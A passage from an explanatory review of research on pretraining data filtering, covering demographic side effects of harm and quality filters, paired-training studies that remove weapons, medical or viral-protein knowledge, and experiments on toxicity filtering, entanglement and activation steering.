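| fastText | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality (Reddit links) | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher overall rate than mentions of men, although the difference for Perspective API was tiny. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women more underrepresented.

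The harm filters consistently reduced women's share of mentions, but only slightly. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after the C4 word list, which removed the most of the five. The quality filters had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The one based on Reddit links would raise women's share to 24.7%, so a developer who used both kinds of filter might increase women's share overall. But quality filters are a poor substitute for safety filters. The one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

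*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a quality filter for image datasets that keeps pictures whose captions match them well. The filter excluded data related to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates.

The averages also don't show which women are removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people mentioned in the flagged sentences. Among Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which was not in their top five before filtering. Men's occupations barely changed. At least part of the gender gap therefore seems to come from women and pornography actually appearing together in the text, and the researchers acknowledge that removing such text is not necessarily bad.

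The profanity-check filter flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText filter flagged, so two developers who both say they removed toxic text may have removed mostly different sentences.

The audit covers only people with entries in Wikidata, who are disproportionately Western and male, and it misses general references such as "women" or "Nigerians". In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) included such references and compared four filters on 72,659 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

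Every sentence in the comparison had already triggered some filter, so these figures are not deletion rates. Selecting sentences this way can itself create or exaggerate differences between groups, just as a filter can make unrelated words look related.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how warts are examined, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. The filters' true error rate could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

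### How to audit a filter

Together, these studies suggest a procedure with four steps.

The first step is to count how often important words appear before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with image captions for its image generator DALL·E 2. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which words to count can use the method in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which compares all the words in the deleted and kept documents and lists those that best distinguish the two. The researchers then calculated how often their filter removed documents with a given feature, relative to the average. In one collection of chatbot conversations, the filter removed those in English at 1.46 times the average rate.

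The second step is to calculate association scores for pairs of concepts before and after filtering, since a pair can become rare while each word stays common. None of the audits described here appears to have done this. They confirm that filters remove neighbouring concepts unevenly, but the prediction that filters weaken particular harmless associations is still based mainly on calculation.

The third step is to measure deletion rates by group and topic together. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who had made each site and where, then tested filters for quality and for English. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell under a single low-scoring topic, products and equipment. But when the researchers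 held topic constant, Asian pages still had the lowest scores from every language filter. The same method could show how much of the gender gap in a safety filter comes from the subjects that pages about women tend to cover.

The last step is to read a random sample of the deleted documents and estimate how many were deleted by mistake. The sample should reflect the filter's ordinary decisions. If auditors choose mostly difficult cases, they need to correct the estimate for this.

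Every step requires information about the deleted data. An outsider who has only the kept corpus can calculate the "after" figures for the first two steps, but can't calculate deletion rates or look for mistakes. For most commercial models, outsiders don't even have the kept corpus. Published totals would be enough for the first three steps, but the fourth requires someone to read deleted documents.

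Outsiders can also run a published filter on public web text, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did. This shows how the filter treats that text, which may differ from the text the developer started with. Outsiders can't use this method when the filter is secret.

### From the data to the model

Even a complete audit can only show that the data changed. The model might fill the gap from related text, or the removed documents might have taught it little that it couldn't learn elsewhere. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't test this. Stranisci and Hardmeier left the effect on trained models to future work.

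Dodge and colleagues compared one model's behavior with its training data. They asked a T5-based question-answering model 294,000 questions, each requiring a choice between people of two ethnicities. The model tended to favor Jewish people and disfavor Arab people. In C4, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". The model's bias matched the data, but the researchers noted that they hadn't shown that the data caused it. The comparison also used only the text that was kept, so it can't show whether filtering reduced or increased the bias.

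The filter left a clearer trace in T5's vocabulary. T5's developers chose its English tokens from the filtered text, where the word "sex" never appears, so the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex". This doesn't prove that T5 handles the word less well, because language models often process words in pieces. To find out, researchers would need to train a second T5 on the unfiltered text and compare the two.

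## Paired training: removing dangerous knowledge and measuring related science

Researchers use *paired training* to find out whether filtering the training data affects a model. They train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both the same tests. If the model trained on filtered data does worse on a harmless subject, the cause is either the filter or chance variation between training runs.

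At least five groups have removed scientific knowledge from training data. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic deleted information about weapons of mass destruction, and EleutherAI deleted text related to biological weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Neil Rathi and Alec Radford) deleted medical content while trying to keep biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did the same with a different filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) deleted viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from proteins instead of text.

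Most of these researchers mainly wanted to know whether retraining the model later would restore the deleted knowledge, and they found that filtering delays its return but doesn't prevent it. They tested harmless subjects mostly to check that the filter hadn't done obvious damage, so those tests are often less thorough.

The table compares the experiments. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

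| Study | Deleted category | Share deleted | Parameters | Nearest harmless test | Result on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons knowledge | Not disclosed | "Medium" | Chemistry and biology questions | No significant loss at the chosen threshold |
| EleutherAI | Biological-weapons knowledge | 8.4% of documents | 6.9 billion | High-school and college biology | Minor effect reported |
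| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 3% to 50% of tokens | Up to 1.8 billion | Biology papers and questions | Slight loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 20% of tokens | Up to 1 billion | Biology questions | Clear loss |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 0.1% to 4.8% of proteins | Up to 3 billion | Non-viral proteins | Almost no change |

### Small changes on broad tests

To measure harmful knowledge, Chen and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about science that could help someone build a weapon. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that margin.

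At the same threshold, performance did not drop significantly on any harmless test. The tests covered chemistry and biology, mathematics, computer code, and ordinary prose, and included MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects from law to virology. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which probably reflects noise.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment could easily have missed a small side effect. The intended effect was only 2.9 percentage points. If the filter had lowered chemistry and biology scores by a third as much, the drop would have been about one point. MMLU has fewer than 800 high-school and college questions in those subjects, so chance alone could produce a difference that size.

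The filter may also have been unusually likely to pass. The invented harmless documents that Chen and colleagues used to rank their classifiers were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, so the ranking favoured classifiers that keep text resembling the exam. They also appear to have chosen the threshold after comparing results at several, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is.

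EleutherAI trained its models on 550 billion tokens. Its strong filter used the word list without the classifier and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with more scientific and instruction-like text.

Most of these documents were probably harmless. EleutherAI also built a filter that checked flagged documents with its trained classifier and deleted only those rated more likely hazardous than not. This filter removed 0.94% of documents from the main stage, so by that standard, about nine in ten of the strong filter's deletions there were unnecessary.

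To look for side effects, EleutherAI plotted scores for high-school and college biology separately from those for 53 other MMLU subjects. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the knowledge the filter targeted. The researchers describe the effect on general abilities as minor and see no apparent net loss outside biology. Across all 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%.

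We can't learn much about a model's knowledge of biology from that overall average. Only 454 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions cover high-school or college biology. If a filter lowered a model's score on those questions by ten points and had no effect elsewhere, the average would fall by only about 0.3 points.

The 53 "non-biology" subjects include anatomy, clinical knowledge and two medical courses, so they aren't a clean comparison either. The filter could well have removed useful medical text, because EleutherAI's word list contains terms such as "immunosuppressive therapies" and "memory b cells". But any resulting drop in medical scores would be hard to see in an average that also covers law, history and philosophy.

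### Protein models

Some of the best evidence that filtering can be precise comes from protein models. These learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence, as some language models predict hidden words. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter deleted every viral protein and its close relatives.

They measured each model's *loss*, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the right answer. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size. On viral proteins, the broadest filter raised the loss by 0.16 in the 650-million-parameter model.

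The other tests gave similar results. As the models grew, they became better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. The two largest filtered models were slightly better than their unfiltered counterparts at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch.

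When a filter deleted only some families of viruses, the 650-million-parameter model lost little performance on the remaining families. The exceptions were mostly families with few test sequences, for which the estimates are less reliable.

This is good evidence that a model can lose one category and keep a similar one, but text is harder to filter. A database records which organism each protein comes from, so the filter doesn't have to infer this from the sequence. A web page can also cover several topics, so deleting one because it discusses a dangerous virus can remove a paragraph about cattle disease, which can't happen when deleting a viral protein.

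Maiwald and colleagues also discuss Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so researchers can test what it does badly but can't tell how much of that the filter caused.

### Refilling the gap

The text that a developer uses to replace deleted documents can also affect the results.

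EleutherAI tried a weaker filter that was the same as the strong one in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage. The weaker filter deleted 4.96% of documents in the final stage, and the researchers replaced them with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the proportion of scientific text roughly the same.

The model trained this way scored 44.8% on MMLU, almost the same as the unfiltered model, whereas the strong filter had lowered the score by 1.7 points. But the weaker filter also deleted only about half as many documents in the final stage, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the replacements.

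Replacements like these can still leave the mix of scientific text skewed. In the earlier "pathogen" example, the filter kept 60 of 300 documents on laboratory methods. A developer could add 240 approved documents to bring the total back to 300. But if the classifier approves school experiments and rejects most professional virology, the model will mainly learn what happens in school laboratories. The number of documents on each topic would look normal, and the model's biology exam scores might too, because exams mostly cover the kind of material the classifier approves.

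Another of EleutherAI's results shows why small differences are hard to interpret. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1% with the weaker filter. Removing biological-weapons text shouldn't make a model better at this, so the cause could be the changed mix of documents or chance variation between training runs. Either could also hide a loss of a point or two in biology, or make it look as if there were one.

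### Losses close to the boundary

The side effects become clearer when a filter deletes more. Chen and colleagues observed that an overly aggressive weapons filter did the most damage in chemistry and biology, as the missing-data account predicts.

Rathi and Radford examined the trade-off more systematically. They chose medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine included diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not public health, pregnancy or animal behavior.

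One study trained models with 521 million parameters on text from which between 3% and 50% of the tokens had been removed, and measured their loss on medical and biology papers. Stricter filters removed more medical knowledge but also more knowledge of other subjects. A related experiment suggested that even a poor classifier can remove most of a subject if the developer sets a strict threshold and trains a large enough model. A developer with a poor classifier may therefore choose to delete too much, which would weaken the model's knowledge of harmless subjects.

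Rathi and Radford also tested models with 1.8 billion parameters, using the filter threshold that best balanced missed medical text against false alarms. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams. Token-level filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi used a more sensitive test and found a larger effect. They mainly studied a method that also trains a model against some of the deleted text, but they report results for filtering alone. They deleted the documents that looked most medical until they had removed 20% of all tokens. In a test sample, this removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents removed were not medical.

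They then asked each model exam questions without answer options and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. The table shows the increase in loss from filtering alone, averaged over the tokens in the answer.

| Parameters | Other subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 224 million | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 521 million | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
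| 1,030 million | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |

In the largest model, the increase of 0.44 means that each token of a correct biology answer received about 36% less probability. These reductions multiply over a whole answer, so a typical five-token answer would be about one-ninth as likely. In other subjects, the reduction was only about 3% per token.

The filtered models also did slightly better than the unfiltered ones on the kinds of web text that the filter kept. They spent more of their training on such text, so the formula for keep probabilities predicts this improvement.

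Whether filtering does more damage to medicine or biology depends on the measure. On the exam questions, it hurt performance in medicine about three to four times as much as in biology. But when Glarou and Jaggi measured their smallest models' loss on scientific text, the increase from filtering was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as large for biology as for medicine.

Some of the loss in biology may have been intended, because school biology covers the human body and Glarou and Jaggi counted human anatomy and physiology as medicine. Their filter was also deliberately broad, and they trained each model only once. The biology loss showed no clear trend as the models grew to a billion parameters, so we can't use it to predict the effect on larger models. Training against the deleted text as well increased the biology loss to between 0.59 and 1.01.

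### Deleting words instead of documents

Token-level filtering should cause less of this damage. Rathi and Radford found that their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. They also found that only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document-level filter must therefore either delete a lot of harmless text or keep many medical passages.

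The experiments used two kinds of token-level filtering. In one, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the tokens. Across the thresholds tested, token-level filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document-level filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

Training with placeholders was also more effective at removing medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford estimated that an unfiltered model could match their largest document-filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computation. It would need less than one seven-thousandth to match the model trained with placeholders.

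Glarou and Jaggi's results are less favourable. Their placeholder filter hid 15% of tokens (20% for the largest model) and raised the biology loss by 0.61 to 1.01. At every model size, this was a larger increase than document-level filtering caused. But the placeholder filter raised the medical loss much more, by 2.39 to 3.04. With both methods, the biology loss rose by about a quarter to a third as much as the medical loss.

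Rathi and Radford's comparison is fairer because it matches the two methods on how much medical ability they remove. A document-level filter strict enough to remove as much medicine as the placeholders did might have harmed biology even more. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's figures suggest that token-level filtering doesn't fully protect a neighbouring subject, since a medical token can also matter for understanding biology.

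### When a word loses one of its meanings

Rathi and Radford also publish their models' answers to five randomly chosen medical questions, including how to tell a cold from Covid. The unfiltered model described a cold as an illness with a sore throat and runny nose. All three filtered models described it at least partly as a low temperature. The one trained with document-level filtering wrote that a cold typically occurs below 40°F.

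The filter removed most medical uses of "cold" but left its many uses in text about weather, cooking and engineering, so the model learned the word mainly as a term for low temperature. In the same way, a model could learn "anthrax" mainly as the name of a band.

Another question asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning. One of the token-filtered models blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

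Both topics are medical, so the filter was supposed to make the models worse at them. The models still answered fluently, using associations that remained in the text, and gave no sign that anything was missing from their training data. Five questions are too few to measure how often this happens, but if it happened to a neighbouring concept, a user might not notice.

### What multiple-choice scores can miss

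A multiple-choice score depends only on which option a model gives the highest probability, so it can stay the same while the probabilities change a lot. For example, a model might give four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% without filtering, and 39%, 33%, 14% and 14% with it. If the first option is correct, both models get the question right, but the loss on the correct answer is 0.43 higher with filtering. That is about the increase Glarou and Jaggi measured for biology in their largest model.

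This difference could matter in practice because chatbots often choose their words partly at random, according to the probabilities. A model that answered this question in proportion to its probabilities would be wrong 61% of the time after filtering, compared with 40% before.

Showing the options also makes the test easier. A model that could not produce the correct answer unaided may still pick it from a list. It may even pick correctly from the options alone. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the biology section of WMDP, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

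To deal with this, EleutherAI removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also created a version of the test that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the others. The strong filter lowered the score from 43.0% to 35.4% on the reduced test, and from 36.3% to 24.4% when answers were scored separately. The 24.4% score is no better than guessing, so the ordinary format had made a nearly complete loss of measured knowledge look partial.

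However, EleutherAI made these corrections only for the hazardous questions, and used standard MMLU for harmless biology. Chen and colleagues measured probabilities directly for prose and code, but counted correct choices for chemistry and biology. Both groups therefore used a less sensitive test for the subjects where side effects were most likely.

### Precise filters or insensitive tests?

A developer could reasonably conclude from these experiments that filtering is precise. Scores on broad tests barely changed, and the protein models kept almost all of their ability on non-viral proteins. Basic biology also appears on so many web pages that a model can probably learn it without some of them. If a model can still pass a biology exam, a modest change in the probabilities it assigns may not matter to most users.

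Most of the tests may have been unable to detect the problem, because they averaged over too many unrelated subjects or counted correct choices instead of measuring probabilities. Filtering medicine caused some damage in biology in both of the language studies that measured probabilities there directly (Rathi and Radford; Glarou and Jaggi).

The developer's case is strong for unrelated subjects. Even the sensitive tests showed little change in prose, code, non-biological exam subjects or non-viral proteins. For neighbouring subjects, I think the sceptic has the better argument, but we don't know how large the problem is. Glarou and Jaggi deleted a fifth of their corpus to remove a subject that overlaps heavily with biology. A narrow weapons filter might do much less harm, although even a filter that deletes very little text can remove most examples of a particular association.

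The sceptic's argument also has a gap, because a higher loss in biology shows that the model predicts biology less well, but not that it has learned the wrong associations. A model that had simply read less biology would give correct answers less probability too. The missing-data account also predicts that some harmless associations should strengthen.

### How to test for shifted probabilities

A better experiment would train three models. The first would train on the full corpus and the second on the filtered one. The third, a control, would train on a corpus from which researchers had randomly deleted as many documents in each broad subject as the filter removed.

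The researchers would then choose several hundred pairs of harmless concepts and use the corpus to calculate how the filter should have changed each association. In the "pathogen" example, farming and laboratory methods were equally common before filtering, but afterwards farming was 4.75 times as common as laboratory methods.

Next, they would give the models an unfinished sentence, such as "The article about the pathogen was mainly about", and compare the probability of each topic as the continuation. A model that exactly matched the proportions in its training data would give the topics equal probability before filtering, but would favour farming by 4.75 to one afterwards. A model that had corrected for the missing documents would keep the odds closer to even.

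The pairs should include some associations that the filter strengthened. Training on less biology could explain why a model gives a correct association less probability, but it wouldn't readily explain why a particular harmless association became stronger by about the predicted amount.

Researchers should also repeat the test with more informative prompts, such as a sentence that already mentions incubators and culture dishes, to check that the difference shrinks. EleutherAI found a similar effect for the deleted category itself. It wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and its filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so the missing training data mattered much less.

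Finally, the researchers could compare the predicted and observed changes across all the pairs, using several training runs to allow for chance. If the observed changes were about as large as the predicted ones, the models would be reproducing the distortion in the data, while changes close to zero would mean the models were correcting for it.

Other researchers could do part of this without training a new model, because EleutherAI has released its unfiltered model and versions filtered at several strengths. Researchers could compare these to check whether the changes grow as the filter becomes stricter. They would still have to train the random-deletion model. They would also need to work out which documents the filter removed, because EleutherAI withheld those documents as a safety precaution.

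## Paired training: removing toxic language and testing whether models still recognise it

Developers usually want a model that doesn't produce abuse but can still recognise it, for example to moderate a forum. Filtering toxic language out of the training data could make recognition harder, because it leaves the model fewer examples to learn from. Researchers have also used paired training to test this.

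### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Much of the later debate goes back to an experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, without its usual word-list filter. They used Perspective API to score each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), then deleted documents that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which deleted the least toxic documents.

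To test recognition, they trained each finished model a little further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then had it classify new ones. To test toxic output, they gave the models prompts likely to elicit it and had Perspective API score the replies. They also tested the models on about 30 sets of questions unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the change from the unfiltered model.

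| Documents deleted | Data kept | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |

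The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxic language. Most of the decline was on DynaHate, a set of examples designed to be hard to classify. The score on its fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Toxigen, a set of statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. These losses remained even after the extra training on labelled examples.

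C4's original word list removed 21% of the data and weakened recognition by 1.8%, as much as the classifier did at the 0.5 threshold. But the word list reduced toxic output by only 26%, compared with 35% for the classifier, so the classifier offered a better trade-off. The researchers found the same pattern on the Pile, a more varied corpus, where the strictest filter reduced toxic output by 31% and recognition by 2.7%.

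### Too little toxic text, or too little text?

The strictest filter deleted 39% of the data, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses in question answering may come from having less text. They didn't train a model on a random 61% of the corpus, which would have separated the effect of having less text from the effect of removing that particular text.

Some other results suggest that the amount of data deleted isn't the whole explanation. Question answering improved when the inverse filter deleted 8% of the data, and it improved by 1.2% when a quality filter deleted 27%.

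The toxic documents in C4 were also about 2.5 times as long as the average document and tended to score higher for quality. In the Pile, books contained the most profane and sexual language of any source but were also among the best written. A toxicity filter can therefore remove a lot of good prose along with the abuse.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the missing control, though on a deliberately small corpus. Deleting the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful slightly lowered the model's performance, and deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered it about as much. The full reduction in bias came only from deleting the toxic sentences. The similar drops in performance suggest that the loss in general ability may come mostly from having less training data, but they don't show whether the same is true of any loss in the ability to recognise toxic language.

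The results for general ability may also depend on model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered web text with several quality-filtered versions. Large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered text, and larger models reached that point earlier in training. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much general ability today's much larger models would gain or lose.

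### When a rare concept shares a direction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training a model on toxic text makes it easier to correct afterwards. Their explanation starts with how a neural network represents concepts.

At each step, a network turns text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, and text further along that direction has more of the concept. But a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

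When two concepts share a direction, they interfere with each other, because a change in one looks partly like a change in the other. This interference is tolerable if the resulting errors do little damage to the model's predictions overall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as a reason rare concepts are natural candidates for sharing.

Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

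E(i) = the maximum of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

Here v(i) is the unit vector for the direction of concept *i*, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The measure uses the cosine's absolute value because two concepts with exactly opposite directions also can't be changed separately.

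The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model with four dimensions. Its training data came from three simple sequence generators, each with four distinct sequences, so the model had to represent twelve concepts. In any arrangement of twelve directions in four dimensions, at least two must overlap by 0.43 or more.

They then made one generator's sequences rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity. The rare sequences were more entangled than the common ones, which had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Adding more of the rare sequences sharply reduced their entanglement towards that average.

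### Adding toxic text to a larger model

To see whether this happens with toxicity, Li and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on C4, which they treated as clean, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. They varied the proportion of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs for each mixture.

Every model trained on the same amount of C4, so none lost clean text. This avoids one problem with the 2023 experiment, but the model with the most 4chan data trained on 25.7 billion tokens and the one with none on 20.1 billion. Some of the differences between models could therefore come from the extra training.

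The researchers tested recognition with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to separate two kinds of text with a straight boundary in a model's internal numbers. They used 8,960 labelled statements from Toxigen to fit a probe to each attention head, a component that passes information between words. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the one trained with none (p = 0.0002).

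The average gain is small, but the number of highly accurate heads also increased, and the researchers later used those heads for steering. They also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic in the model trained without 4chan data, and about 11 were toxic in the model trained with it.

A moderate amount of 4chan data also raised scores on MMLU, while recognition of toxicity kept improving as the proportion of 4chan data grew. The MMLU result is weak evidence because these models probably scored not far above guessing, given that EleutherAI's much larger unfiltered model scored only 44.9%.

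The largest effect appeared when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic by shifting the activity of each model's 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity as it wrote. The table gives the toxicity of replies to Toxigen prompts, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much this steering damaged the model's general ability.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
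|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. But with weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and the steering did much less damage. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity to 20.1 and strong steering reduced the clean model's to 13.3.

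However, the same strength of steering damaged the 4chan model more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, since moving along a well-separated direction should disturb other concepts less. The 4chan model's advantage is that it needed much less steering to reach a given level of toxicity.

The best proportion of 4chan data was about 10%. Beyond that, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

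The benefit of including 4chan data also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, toxicity was 38.9 without 4chan data and 27.5 with 10%. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, it was 39.3 without 4chan data and 37.6 with 10%. The researchers also attacked the strongly steered models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, but with only 200 prompts this difference could be due to chance.

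### Why entanglement is different from shifted associations

Entanglement depends on how often a concept appears, whereas the earlier calculations concern what appears alongside it. Deleting a random 95% of the toxic documents in a corpus would leave their mix of subjects unchanged. But toxicity would be about 20 times rarer, and the model might store it in a direction that overlaps with those of other concepts.

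The reverse can also happen. In the "pathogen" example, the filter raised farming's share of the documents without making it rare, so there would be no particular reason for it to become entangled.

The two mechanisms should also respond differently to model size. A larger model has more dimensions and can give more concepts their own direction, which should reduce entanglement. It would not necessarily correct skewed probabilities, and might learn them more precisely.

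Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the toy model, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real one. For the larger models, they inferred it from probe accuracy, but a probe might also become more accurate simply because the model has learned more about abusive language.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) raises the further difficulty that directions may overlap because the concepts are related, not just because the model has a limited number of dimensions. If the direction for toxicity lay close to the one for religion, the cause could be a lack of examples, or it could be an association in the data, if a lot of abuse is about religion. These two causes would be hard to tell apart.

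### Recognising medicine without having learned it

Rathi and Radford's experiments seem to suggest the opposite. Their filters left models scoring close to chance on medical exams, but a linear probe could still separate medical tokens from other tokens in these models. The probe was only slightly less accurate than in an unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

They also tested whether the models could learn to refuse medical questions. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried new questions of both kinds. The results depended on how they had filtered the training data:

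- The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
- The model that could read medical tokens during training, but did not learn to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- The model trained with document-level filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

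Document-level filtering did poorly partly because of how the models were trained to refuse. When the researchers trained them to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions and performed only slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The model with placeholders had never seen medical tokens in a medical context, so health questions would have been unfamiliar to it. Those tokens were familiar to the model that saw them during training.

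Document-level filtering also leaves a lot of medical language in the corpus. At least 19% of all documents passed the filter even though more than a tenth of their text was medical. Glarou and Jaggi note that any medical documents the filter misses can still be used in ordinary training.

But familiarity doesn't fully explain these results. All medical language was familiar to the unfiltered model, yet it learned to refuse better than the model trained with document-level filtering. Perhaps the document-filtered model had seen enough medicine that the subject didn't look new, but hadn't learned enough to recognise it reliably.

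The researchers also tested whether probes could tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Token-level filtering made this much harder, while document-level filtering did not. This fits the explanation, because two medical fields would look equally unfamiliar to a model trained on neither. But they used only models with 61 million parameters, and larger models might do better.

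A model that refuses questions because they look unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about related concepts. The ordinary questions in this experiment were unlikely to reveal this, because they were general instructions with the medical ones removed. A better test would include questions about animal diseases or laboratory methods, topics that a medical filter could easily make rare in the training data.

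### Is a missing topic easier to notice than a missing attribute?

Rathi and Radford argue that their results don't contradict the earlier ones, because medicine is a topic, whereas toxicity is an attribute that text on any topic can have. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model that has never trained on it can detect that the words are new. But an insult may consist entirely of common words, so a model that has rarely seen them used abusively has no unfamiliar words to identify it by.

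*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) supports the first half of this argument. Brzezinka asked twelve chat models about real and invented Polish people and places. In every model family, a probe could distinguish the real names from the invented ones before the model began its answer.

Only one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, refused questions on its own. When Brzezinka shifted its internal activity towards "unfamiliar", its refusals of questions about well-known names rose from 24% to 100%. Shifting it the other way reduced refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. An internal familiarity signal can therefore drive refusals in at least one model. But the experiment tested individual names rather than whole subjects, and none of the models had a topic deliberately removed from its training data. The results from the other models also show that unfamiliarity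 alone is not enough to make a model refuse.

A chess experiment suggests that models don't always treat situations missing from their training as unfamiliar. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a model to predict chess moves other than replies to check. When in check, the model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

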